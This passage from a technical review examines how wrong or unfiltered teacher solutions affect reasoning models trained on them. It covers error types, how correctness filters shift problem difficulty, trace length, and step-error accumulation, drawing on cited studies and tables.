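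This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' step error rate, which counts a carried-forward mistake only once. The kind of task may partly explain the difference. In a word problem, a wrong number usually goes through the same operations as the right one, so the student model is still trained on the correct method. In a procedure such as sorting a list, a wrong value can change which operation comes next. Havrilla and Iyer note that carried-forward noise sometimes made their solutions much longer, a sign that the procedure itself had changed.

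They recommend removing data with a lot of carried-forward error and worrying less about moderate local error. They also guess that solutions written by large models contain mostly local error. That guess looks doubtful, because *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* examined wrong-answer traces and found that early errors typically carried through to the end.

### The cost of each type of error

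That paper also comes closest to comparing error types. The researchers took six types from real model failures: a miscalculation, an unsupported number, a wrong operation, a correct number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step and a missing step. They introduced these into GSM8K solutions one type at a time, in either the first or the last equation. In some versions they corrupted both the reasoning and the answer, and in others only one.

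The 13.8 percent average for fully corrupted data covers a wide range of results. The most harmful of the 360 versions lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, to almost zero. The average is also hard to interpret as a measure of the effect of bad reasoning, because a third of the versions had sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A student model that learns to do this fails the test even when its reasoning is sound.

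Some of the inserted errors also contain numbers that no capable teacher would write, although the error types come from real failures. In one example, the program replaces 6 × 2 = 12 with 6 × 2 = 10.41722, which leads to a class of 15.626 students.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after fine-tuning removed most of the damage. The student that started from correct solutions reached 60.7 percent, and the worst result from corrupted solutions was only 1.8 points lower. A student fine-tuned on just eight examples, each a single addition with a wrong answer, reached 69.3 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning. Errors in the fine-tuning data may therefore matter little to a developer who plans to add reinforcement learning, at least on problems this easy.

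*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B the beginning of a solution with exactly one error and used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right answer. Training on reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule, taught the model to recover from bad starts better than training on calculation errors did, and a mixture worked best. The more serious type of error was therefore more useful here, but the model was learning to recover from errors, whereas supervised fine-tuning would have taught it to write them.

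### Knights and knaves

Logic puzzles allow a further test because a program can generate them with their solutions. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles with two to eight people.

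In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on answers without reasoning steps, and made every answer wrong by switching the roles of one or more people. The model still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct, since a wrong answer to a five-person puzzle can still have up to four roles right.

That explanation has a problem. If the number of switched roles is equally likely to be anything from one to five, three of the five are wrong on average, so a student that followed the majority of the evidence would learn to get the roles backwards. Some of the improvement may instead come from learning the form of the answer, which has to name a role for every person.

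The stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, gained nothing from training on five-person puzzles when all the answers were wrong, and it got worse at easier puzzles. It improved when at most half of the answers were wrong. This fits the idea that more capable models benefit less from the form of an example and are harmed more by errors in its content, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Xie and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on full solutions with damaged reasoning. In one set, they replaced one step in each solution with a step from another puzzle. In another, they shuffled all the steps. The model improved in both cases, but it learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy with one bad step than with clean solutions, and it did even worse with shuffled steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from the final answers, which seem to have stayed correct. If the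 answers were correct, accuracy fell as the reasoning became more disordered even though the outcome error rate was zero in all three sets.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

A mistake can even improve the training data if the solution corrects it at once. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated elementary word problems. Some quantities in these problems depend on others, and the typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. The researchers inserted such mistakes into correct solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and a correct step.

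All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so those trained on mistakes saw fewer problems. The mistake rate in the table is the chance of inserting a false start before each step. The average covers two sets of problems, one harder than the other. The last column gives accuracy on 23-operation problems from the easier set, where the training problems had at most 15 operations.

| Training data | Average over all tests | Problems with 23 operations |
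|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| Real mistakes, 20 percent rate | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| Real mistakes, 50 percent rate | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Fake mistakes, 10 percent rate | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| Fake mistakes, 50 percent rate | 74.6 | 54.7 |

The models did not learn to make mistakes. When trained on data with a 20 percent error rate, they went back to correct a mistake less than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues point out that a correct step is still the most likely continuation because the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. Excluding the mistakes from the training loss made almost no difference.

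The fake mistakes are easier to produce because making them doesn't require understanding the solution. Ye and colleagues took a later step from the same solution, inserted its opening too early and followed it with the marker. But some of those steps could have come earlier, so the marker sometimes retracts a valid step. That may be why a high rate of fake mistakes did so much harm.

The benefit did not extend to fine-tuning that updates only a small share of a model's parameters. Ye and colleagues first trained a model on solutions without mistakes, then fine-tuned it this way on corrected mistakes. Its average accuracy was 91.8 percent before the fine-tuning and ranged from 85.2 to 92.9 percent afterward. Updating all the parameters worked, but it took as much data as the original training. Li and colleagues had found that updating a small share was enough to teach long reasoning traces,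 but their model was large, and its earlier training may already have included many corrections.

Recent methods apply the idea to ordinary fine-tuning while trying not to teach the mistake itself. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a student on a first attempt, a critique and a revision. If the first attempt is wrong, the loss excludes its tokens, so the mistake remains in the context but the student learns to produce only the critique and the revision. This precaution was unnecessary in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but the mistakes in their training data were short and varied, and a complete wrong solution gives the student much more to imitate.

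In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a tutor model with access to a reference solution monitors the teacher model as it generates a reasoning trace. When the teacher stops making progress, the tutor cuts the trace back to the last verified step and inserts a hint, and the teacher continues from there. This keeps the correct part of a failed attempt, whereas an answer check would discard the whole attempt.

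*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) separates random slips from persistent errors by sampling several attempts from the student model. If most attempts reach the same wrong answer, the method attributes the error to a misconception and has the teacher model address it in several ways, such as working backwards or using another approach.

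## How filtering for correctness removes hard problems from the training data

Teachers make more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones, so a correctness filter mostly discards solutions to hard problems. Suppose a teacher writes one solution to each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones right. The filter keeps 90 easy solutions and 20 hard ones, so a training set that was half easy becomes 82 percent easy. In general, if a share $e$ of the problems is easy and the teacher solves easy and hard problems at rates $p_e$ and $p_h$, the easy share after filtering is

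$$\frac{e\,p_e}{e\,p_e + (1-e)\,p_h}$$

The discarded solutions have the opposite mix, with 10 from easy problems and 80 from hard ones. Switching from correct-only to wrong-only training therefore makes the problems harder as well as the answers wrong, and these two changes can move accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a student model scores 40 percent after training on correct solutions to easy problems, gains up to 10 points in proportion to the share of hard problems, and loses up to 5 points in proportion to the share of wrong answers.

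| Training set | Solutions | From hard problems | With wrong answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 110 | 18% | 0% | 41.8 |
| Unfiltered | 200 | 50% | 45% | 42.8 |
| Wrong only | 90 | 89% | 100% | 43.9 |

Wrong answers always do harm in this example, yet the filtered set gives the lowest score. Yu and colleagues did not match the problems in their comparison, which could have hidden part of the harm from wrong answers in the same way.

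Sampling more solutions per problem keeps more of the hard problems but does not restore the balance between hard and easy ones. With 16 attempts per problem, the teacher solves 97 percent of the hard problems at least once, which keeps them in the filtered set, but easy problems still supply about 82 percent of the solutions in that set. A problem that the teacher solves on only 2 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of being kept after 16 attempts.

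### Programs that fail their tests

For *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write Python solutions, with reasoning traces, to competitive programming problems. Of these solutions, 445,618 were for questions from CodeContests, which includes unit tests, and only 151,251 (34 percent) passed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on the passing solutions, on an equal number of failing ones, and on the whole set.

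| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, the student scored 5.3 points higher when trained on incorrect solutions than when trained on correct ones. The scores average 64 attempts at each of 279 problems, so randomness in sampling the answers adds an error of only about half a point. Repeating the training could still change the scores.

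Ahmad and colleagues looked for an explanation by sorting the correct and incorrect solutions into four difficulty levels, and found that the incorrect ones came from harder questions. DeepSeek-R1's results on LiveCodeBench suggest how large such a difference can be. The model solved 98.5 percent of the easy problems, 79.8 percent of the medium ones and 37.4 percent of the hard ones. If a training pool had equal numbers of each and the teacher solved them at these rates, filtering for correctness would change the mix as follows.

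| Training set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Correct only | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Incorrect only | 2% | 24% | 74% |

These shares are illustrative, not the actual mix in the training data. The teacher's pass rate on the training questions was lower than its rate on hard LiveCodeBench problems, so most of the questions were probably hard for it.

Difficulty does not explain all the results. The CodeContests test is much harder for the student than LiveCodeBench, so practice on hard questions should help there too, but training on incorrect solutions gave an advantage of only 0.2 points. Trace length may also contribute, because DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces on harder problems.

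Correct solutions can also be better examples of how to reason. Ahmad and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problem. Self-evaluation and subgoal setting each made up a larger share of the correct traces than of the incorrect ones on 58 percent of problems, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Filtering for correctness therefore selects traces with slightly better reasoning habits, but in this dataset the student model did better when its training data included the harder questions.

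### Answer filters in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project, which builds public training data for reasoning models, compared filters using training sets of equal size. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) collected 63,200 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. For each filter, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the solutions it kept. The table shows the results for mathematics data, including those for a randomly chosen set and the full set.

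| Training solutions | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| 31,600 chosen at random | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| 31,600 accepted by a GPT judge | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 |

The judge's selection lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points compared with random selection, more than twice the standard error of the difference. It raised the science score by 1.6 points, which is close to the noise. The best filters for programming and science data were a text classifier that favored solutions resembling DeepSeek-R1's and a rule that kept the longest answers, neither of which checked correctness. Training on all the answers did about as well as any filter in all three subjects, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

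They selected hard questions before collecting solutions, which helps explain this result. For programming, they kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, and for mathematics and science, those to which a language model wrote the longest responses. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best selection method improved average scores by 4 percent for mathematics and 6 percent for programming. A correctness filter would then remove many solutions to the hardest of these questions, undoing part of the selection.

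An earlier dataset from the project, OpenThoughts-114K, did use verification. To measure the effect of verification, Guha and colleagues trained student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on verified and unverified versions of the dataset.

| Student and data | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, verified | 41.9 | 62.0 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| 7B, unverified | 45.0 | 64.6 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
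| 32B, verified | 64.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 63.7 |
| 32B, unverified | 62.1 | 81.4 | 43.8 | 60.5 |

Verification lowered the smaller student's overall score by 3.1 points and raised the larger student's by 2.4. Each student's score moved in the same direction in all three subjects. The choice of data was the same for both students, so a change in difficulty can explain the reversal only if students of different sizes respond to it differently. The larger student may already be capable enough to gain little from extra hard problems, while errors in the solutions still harm it. That would fit Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student, which lost about 3 points when trained only on wrong solutions. But two students are too few to establish a size at which filtering starts to help.

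Verification can also remove whole kinds of problem. Some mathematics questions in OpenThoughts-114K ask for a proof, which has no final number to compare with a reference. When Guha and colleagues removed these questions, the 7B student's overall score fell from 41.9 to 39.4. Most of the loss was in programming, where the score was very noisy, and the science score rose, so the overall drop is weak evidence that the proofs themselves helped.

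A stricter check lowered accuracy more. For OpenThoughts-114K, a language model had judged whether answers matched. Guha and colleagues replaced it with a program that extracts and compares the answers, which cut the dataset from 114,000 to 83,000 examples. The student's score on the 500-problem MATH test fell from 89.0 to 82.2 percent when the same program graded the test, and from 84.4 to 55.0 percent with the benchmark's original grader. The second drop is so much larger that answer format must account for much of it. The stricter filter seems to have favored solutions with answers in a format that the new program could read but the original grader could not.

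For programming, GPT-4o-mini wrote unit tests, and the experiment compared training on 16,000 examples that passed with training on 16,000 chosen at random. The random set gave higher scores on all three benchmarks, including 38.5 against 36.0 percent on LiveCodeBench. Some of the unit tests may have been faulty, in which case the filter also discarded correct programs.

### More problems or more reliable answers

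The OpenThoughts filters changed the mix of problems while the size of the set stayed the same. In practice, filtering also leaves less data. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with 150,000 machine-written mathematics problems. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote three solutions to each. The problems had no reference answers, so most of the rules for keeping a problem depended on whether the three answers agreed. For each rule, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on one solution per problem, first with every problem that passed and then with 45,000 of them.

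| Rule | Problems kept | MATH score, all kept | MATH score, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| A model judges the problem solvable | 70,000 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 59.4 | 56.1 |
| Keep all, use the first solution | 150,000 | 61.1 | 55.8 |
| Keep all, use the majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 60.9 | 56.6 |

When the training sets are the same size, the five scores differ by at most 1 point, about the standard error of a difference on this 5,000-problem test. The strictest rule probably gives the most reliable answers but also the easiest problems, so the loss from easier problems could cancel the gain from more reliable answers. When the student trains on everything that passes, its score rises with the number of problems.

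The third and fifth rows differ only in the 60,000 problems on which the teacher was least reliable, those for which all three answers disagreed. At most one of three different answers can be right, so at least two thirds of the first solutions to these problems should have wrong answers, assuming the program compared the answers correctly. Adding these solutions still raised the MATH score from 59.4 to 60.9 percent and the GSM8K score from 84.5 to 86.4 percent. The larger set also gave the student more training steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

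### The long traces that disappear

Hard problems also tend to produce long traces. In *Hint Tuning*, the student trained on all 1,000 traces did better than the one trained on the 421 correct traces on two small competition tests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. *Hint Tuning* attributes the difference to the long, exploratory traces on difficult problems that the filter removed. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct-only set.

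The students' responses give this account some support. On HMMT, the student trained on all traces wrote an average of 15,600 tokens per problem, compared with 9,300 for the student trained only on correct traces. But on AIME the averages were similar, at 7,500 and 8,100 tokens respectively. Training also cut sequences off at 32,768 tokens, so neither student could have seen the longest traces in full.

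The comparison changed the number, length, difficulty and correctness of the examples all at once. The training also had an unusual purpose, which was to shorten the responses of a student that was already a strong reasoning model. The student scored 73.3 percent on AIME before this training and 50 percent or less after training on either set. The formula for building the training data attaches the reference answer to the end of every response. If all 1,000 examples followed this formula, even the traces that went wrong ended with the right answer.

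Guha and colleagues found that removing long traces can hurt performance even when the filter is not based on correctness. They started with 12,000 examples that averaged 11,600 tokens and removed all traces above a maximum length.

| Maximum trace length | Average trace length | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11,593 | 51.4 |
| 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 42.3 |
| 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 39.9 |
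| 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 34.2 |

Each limit also reduced the number of examples, so the loss may not be due to shorter traces alone. But a correctness filter that mostly removes long traces would also leave fewer examples and shorter traces.

### Problems that are hard because they are faulty

A wrong answer to a hard problem may mean that the teacher failed, or that the problem makes no sense. In machine-written data, these cases are difficult to tell apart. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma-2-27B-IT to write new problems with intended answers, starting from the MATH training set. A smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, then tried each problem 16 times. The paper measured difficulty by the solve rate, the share of attempts that matched the intended answer, and kept problems with solve rates between 10 and 90 percent.

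To test the problems, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, solved them independently, and a problem counted as valid if the model's answer matched the intended one. Problems with lower solve rates were less often valid. Many "hard" problems were therefore probably broken, and some solutions that passed the answer check would have matched a wrong reference answer.

Training on the harder problems nevertheless worked better. For each problem, Havrilla and colleagues took one solution that matched the intended answer, then built sets of equal size with different average solve rates. With 32,768 examples, training on a set with an average solve rate of 20 percent gave a MATH score more than 2.5 points higher than training on a set with an average of 80 percent. Since all the solutions matched, the result measures the value of harder problems, minus any harm from the invalid ones among them.

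In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, the average solve rate is 77 percent in the correct-only set and 28 percent in the wrong-only set. That gap is nearly as wide as the one Havrilla and colleagues tested, so it could hide an accuracy loss of about 2 points from training on incorrect reasoning. Most of the losses measured on mathematics benchmarks are no larger than that. The 2-point estimate is rough because it comes from one student model and one benchmark, so it shows only that the selection effect is large enough to matter.

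Some filters try to remove faulty problems by asking a model whether each problem is solvable. Seegmiller and colleagues tested this on the 500-problem MATH test, where every problem is human-written and has an answer.

| MATH level | Problems | Judged solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 86% |
| 2 | 90 | 83% |
| 3 | 105 | 77% |
| 4 | 128 | 69% |
| 5 | 134 | 51% |

The filter rejected 30 percent of these sound problems, including half of those at level 5, the hardest. If a developer applied it to training data with the same mix of difficulty levels, the share of level 5 problems would fall from 27 to 19 percent. The filter doesn't use solutions, but it removes hard problems at a higher rate, as an answer check does, probably because the judging model classifies problems it cannot solve as unsolvable.

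Training on harder data does not always help. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, in which a model reads two conversations, picks the better one, and identifies the turn and type of the flaw in the other. They ranked pairs of conversations by how often 21 language models judged them correctly, and divided them into the hardest 20 percent, the next 20 percent and the remaining 60 percent. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each band, using the same number of pairs. The copy trained on the easiest band scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest, and the copy trained on the middle band scored in between.

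When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they found that wrong or ambiguous labels were concentrated among the hardest. This is expected from the ranking, because good judges disagree with a wrong label, which makes the pair look difficult. Faulty mathematics problems also look difficult, but Havrilla and colleagues had already removed problems with a solve rate below 10 percent, which would include many of the worst.

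The student may also have less to learn from a mislabeled example in this task. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can contain a dozen sound steps, while a wrong label on a pair of conversations only points the student to the wrong turn or flaw. The experiment was also small. After the hand-checked pairs were set aside, 583 remained, so the hardest band had fewer than 120. The test used only pairs with clean labels, which were mostly easier, and this could have favored the student trained on easy pairs.

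### Keeping hard problems in a filtered set

A developer can keep the answer check and give hard problems a larger share of the samples. If the teacher solves a problem at rate $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one correct solution. Four correct solutions take about 4 attempts at a 90 percent success rate, 20 at 20 percent, and 200 at 2 percent. If the teacher never solves a problem, no number of attempts is enough.

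Ahmad and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 produced far fewer successful solutions to hard competition problems than to easy and medium ones, so they sampled several more solutions to each of about 4,500 hard questions. They did not test the effect of this step separately. The largest improvement came at the next stage, when they added new questions and expanded the set to its final 736,712 examples.

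Removing some of the solutions to easy problems takes less compute. In *SPARQ*, each problem contributed all of its matching solutions, so a problem with a 90 percent solve rate supplied about nine times as many as one with a 10 percent rate. Havrilla and colleagues removed three quarters of the solutions to problems with solve rates of at least 50 percent. Accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a point with 100,000 generated problems and fell with 300,000. They suggest that the larger set already contained enough hard problems, so rebalancing helped the student little. The student also had less to train on, because the larger set shrank from 500,000 solutions to 350,000.

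Selecting for both difficulty and variety worked better. The selected set included only problems with at least one matching solution, covered many combinations of mathematical skills, and favored the hardest problems within each combination. A student trained on about 32,000 of these examples scored 45.5 percent on MATH, within 1.5 points of the best student trained on 500,000. At some set sizes, this selection beat a random one by up to 3 points. An answer check can therefore work well if the pool is large enough for a second selection step to restore the hard problems.

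Another option is to filter within difficulty bands, keeping the same number of correct solutions from each. In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, keeping 20 correct solutions from each group would restore the balance but leave only 40 of the original 200 solutions. None of these studies compares such a set with an unfiltered one of the same size. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much the correctness of the remaining solutions would help. They kept the hard problems fixed while raising the share of wrong answers, and found no clear loss of accuracy on MATH.

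A developer can also use the check to choose among solutions while keeping every problem. Seegmiller and colleagues tried this with the rule that uses the majority answer where one exists and the first solution otherwise. Compared with always using the first solution, the rule raised the GSM8K score by 1.6 points and lowered the MATH score by 0.2 points, and both changes were close to the noise. They decided the gain did not justify sampling three solutions per problem and used the first solution in their later experiments.

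## Why filtering may matter less on easy tasks

A correctness filter may matter less on easy problems because the teacher seldom gets them wrong, so the filter discards few solutions. It may also matter less because the solutions are short, which leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate. The student may already be able to solve the problems, in which case it mainly learns how to set out its reasoning. If all students score close to 100 percent, the test can't measure much difference between them.

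"Easy" can describe the training problems or the test problems. The number of mistakes in the data and what the student can learn from it depend on the training problems, while high scores depend on the test problems. Short solutions matter in both training and testing, but they limit the loss of accuracy only in testing.

### Few wrong solutions to remove

If a teacher is right 95 percent of the time on an easy task, 5 percent of the solutions in an unfiltered set have wrong answers. For Bansal and colleagues' Gemma teachers on MATH, the share was over 65 percent. If training only on wrong-answer solutions lowered accuracy by 10 points, and the loss were proportional to their share of the data, leaving out the filter would lower accuracy by 0.5 points with 5 percent wrong answers and by 6.5 points with 65 percent.

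The filter's mistakes also make up a larger share of what it discards on easy problems. Suppose 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong. Out of 100 solutions from the teacher that is right 95 percent of the time, the filter discards about five wrong ones and two correct ones, so more than a quarter of the discarded solutions are correct. With a teacher that is right only 35 percent of the time, about 1 percent of them are.

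Some evidence on this comes from He and colleagues, who combined solutions to hard problems with solutions to easier subtasks. The table shows the student's accuracy on MATH for different shares of wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in the hard set | Subtasks: none wrong | Subtasks: 10 percent wrong | Subtasks: 40 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 48.0 | 43.2 | not tested |
| 50 percent | 45.8 | 48.6 | not tested |
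| 80 percent | 47.2 | 46.8 | 43.8 |

Replacing the last 10 percent of wrong subtask answers with correct ones raised the score by an average of 0.8 points across three comparisons, but the direction of the change varied. Training on the one set with 40 percent wrong answers gave a score 3 points lower than training on the matching set with 10 percent. With 500 test problems, all of these differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with a small benefit from filtering data that is already mostly right.

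A larger share of wrong solutions in the training data does not always lower accuracy further. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student trained on a weaker teacher's solutions scored 53.5 percent when the solutions were all correct, 50.3 percent when they were all wrong, and 50.0 percent when they were an unfiltered mix. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.8 percent after training on only wrong solutions and 30.7 percent after training on the unfiltered mix.

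When student models are trained only on wrong-answer solutions, the outcome error rate is 100 percent however easy the problems are. A low share of errors therefore can't explain differences between these models, such as the one Chandra and colleagues report between GSM8K and Countdown.

Filtering also removes few examples from easy data, so a developer who already has reference answers loses little training data by using them to filter.

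### Short solutions and accumulating errors

Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, and a student gets each step right with probability $p$. If one wrong step ruins the answer, the student solves the problem with probability $p^n$. The table shows what happens if bad training data lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.98.

| Steps | Accuracy at 0.99 | Accuracy at 0.98 | Penalty in points | Share of accuracy lost |
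|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1 | 92.2 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 40 | 66.9 | 44.6 | 22.3 | 33% |
| 69 | 50.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 50% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 98% |

The penalty is largest on problems of medium difficulty. It is small on short problems because both students usually succeed, and on very long ones because both nearly always fail. But the share of accuracy lost keeps rising as problems get longer.

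The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that every step is equally reliable, and that the student never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions to find the length at which a model's success rate drops to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50 percent, this gives 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 34 at $p = 0.98$.

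The independence assumption was fairly accurate in a small test. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, 2025) split two hard AIME problems into subquestions and gave three models eight attempts at each. On a geometry problem, one model solved the four parts at rates of 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 percent. The product of these rates is 19 percent, and the model solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts, or 12.5 percent. In all six combinations of model and problem, the product was within one attempt in eight of the actual result.

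Some steps were much less reliable than others, though. Most failures on the geometry problem came in its last part, and most on the other problem came in computing the volume of a tetrahedron. A problem can be hard because of one difficult step, in which case its length is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a student model will lose.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's reliability also changes as a task goes on. On each turn, models had to look up a word's number in a dictionary they were given and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

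Accuracy on individual turns also fell, partly because of earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models made more errors at turn 100. A student that behaves this way would lose more accuracy on long problems than the formula predicts. Wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, so the effect may be weaker in students trained on long reasoning traces.

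Self-correction reduces the loss an error causes. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), putting a wrong number into a short GSM8K solution reduced accuracy by about 60 percent, whether the error came in the second, third or fourth step, whereas the formula would predict a complete loss. A mistake in a short solution is still serious, although short solutions offer fewer chances to make one.

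Models may recover from early errors more often on easy problems. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final accuracy was 43 percent lower on difficult questions and 33 percent lower on easier ones. This is a correlation, and the questions on which the first step fails are probably harder than others in the same group. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports that early errors usually persist, but it examined only traces with wrong final answers, which excluded any trace in which the model had recovered.

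Researchers also disagree about how quickly accuracy falls with length. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) proposes that each step is less likely to be right than the one before, so accuracy falls at least exponentially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 9 percent of tokens are decisive, and that their number may grow more slowly than the length of the text. If the number of decisive steps grew with the square root of length, the penalties at 4, 40 and 400 steps would be about 2, 6 and 15 points. The penalty would still rise with length, but it would peak at a much higher number of steps.

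Under this formula, if bad data multiplies a small step error rate by $r$, accuracy falls from $A$ to about $A^r$. For Yu and colleagues' student models, a 4 percent increase in the step error rate ($r = 1.04$) would account for the 1-point loss on MATH. The same increase would lower accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points on their other four benchmarks, including AIME. A loss that stays about the same as the tests get harder is therefore compatible with errors accumulating across steps.

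The length of the solutions does not explain why wrong solutions lowered accuracy more on Countdown than on GSM8K and MATH. Chandra and colleagues found an 18-point drop on Countdown, which would require about 66 percent more step errors. The same increase would have lowered their student models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by 17 or 18 points, but accuracy there fell by less than 1 point. The wrong solutions must have done more harm per step on Countdown.

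### Problems the student can already solve

A student model has little to learn from the facts in a solution to a problem it can already solve, but training on that solution can still change how it works through problems. If fine-tuning mostly changes this, as the Behavioral Hypothesis proposes, training on familiar problems should help almost as much as training on new ones.

Yu and colleagues tested whether models improve when trained on problems they can already solve. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on the few hundred problems that each had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. They sampled many solutions to each problem to match the size of a set built from 3,000 random problems. The models improved about as much on all the mathematics benchmarks as models trained on the random problems.

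The improvement therefore probably does not come mainly from new answers. The student may still learn something new, because a solution can show a better method for a familiar problem. A student that solves a problem only 70 percent of the time also has a one in four chance of passing the seven-in-eight test. More importantly, Yu and colleagues varied the problems but did not compare correct and wrong solutions to the familiar ones. That comparison would show directly whether filtering matters less when the student already knows the material.

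Other results support the same conclusion. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on 50 solutions with wrong answers improved a model's reasoning about as much as training on 50 correct ones, even though 50 examples can't contain much mathematics. Yu and colleagues also compared the internal representations of versions of Qwen3-4B as they processed the same solutions to 128 MATH problems. The version trained on correct solutions and the one trained on wrong solutions had nearly identical representations, and both differed greatly from the untrained model's. The two versions could still make different mistakes when writing their own solutions.

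The form of the training solutions mattered much more than their correctness. With the standard loss, short public solutions, averaging 426 tokens, changed three students' mathematics averages by between −4 and +4 points. The teacher's correct solutions, averaging 1,337 tokens, raised the same averages by 12 to 24 points. With the loss $-p$, the short solutions raised the averages by 4 to 18 points, but the students still scored 6 to 8 points lower than with the longer ones. Some of the gap may come from the amount of training, since the students trained on the short solutions once and the longer ones three times.

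Sun and colleagues' results suggest that changing how a model writes out its reasoning is enough for medium problems but not for hard ones. They sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four tiers by how well several models did on them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved about 10 percent of the medium tier before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from it on about 1,000 long traces solved around 90 percent, and the area of mathematics in the training problems hardly mattered. On the hard tier they solved only about 25 percent. With far more data, accuracy on that tier levelled off at about 65 percent, and Sun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to unreliable individual steps.

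Wrong steps in the training data could do more harm on such problems, where the student mainly lacks reliability. This is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues trained only on traces with correct answers. They also defined the tiers partly by the fine-tuned models' results, so the jump on the medium tier might look less clean on new problems.

Training on incorrect solutions can harm a student model even on tasks it could already do. Kabra and colleagues' student could answer most of the clear items on the BBQ test before training, but lost that ability after training only on solutions with wrong answers.

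### Scores near the ceiling or the floor

Suppose that training on wrong solutions halves a student model's odds of solving each problem. A score of 98 percent would fall to 96, a score of 50 to 33, and a score of 5 to 2.6. The same change in odds therefore lowers accuracy by many more points in the middle of the range than near either end.

This pattern resembles the step calculation's, but it does not depend on problem length. A penalty that peaks at medium difficulty would therefore not prove that errors accumulate. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare short and long problems on which the students start with the same accuracy.

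Older benchmarks may be too easy to show differences between strong models. Sun and colleagues left out GSM8K and the 500-problem MATH test because most strong reasoning models already scored near the maximum on them. Short tests can also hide differences. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models that looked alike on the first turn differed widely in how many turns they could complete. If every step must be right, two models with step accuracies of 99% and 98% would differ by 1 point on a one-step test but by 22 points on a 40-step test.

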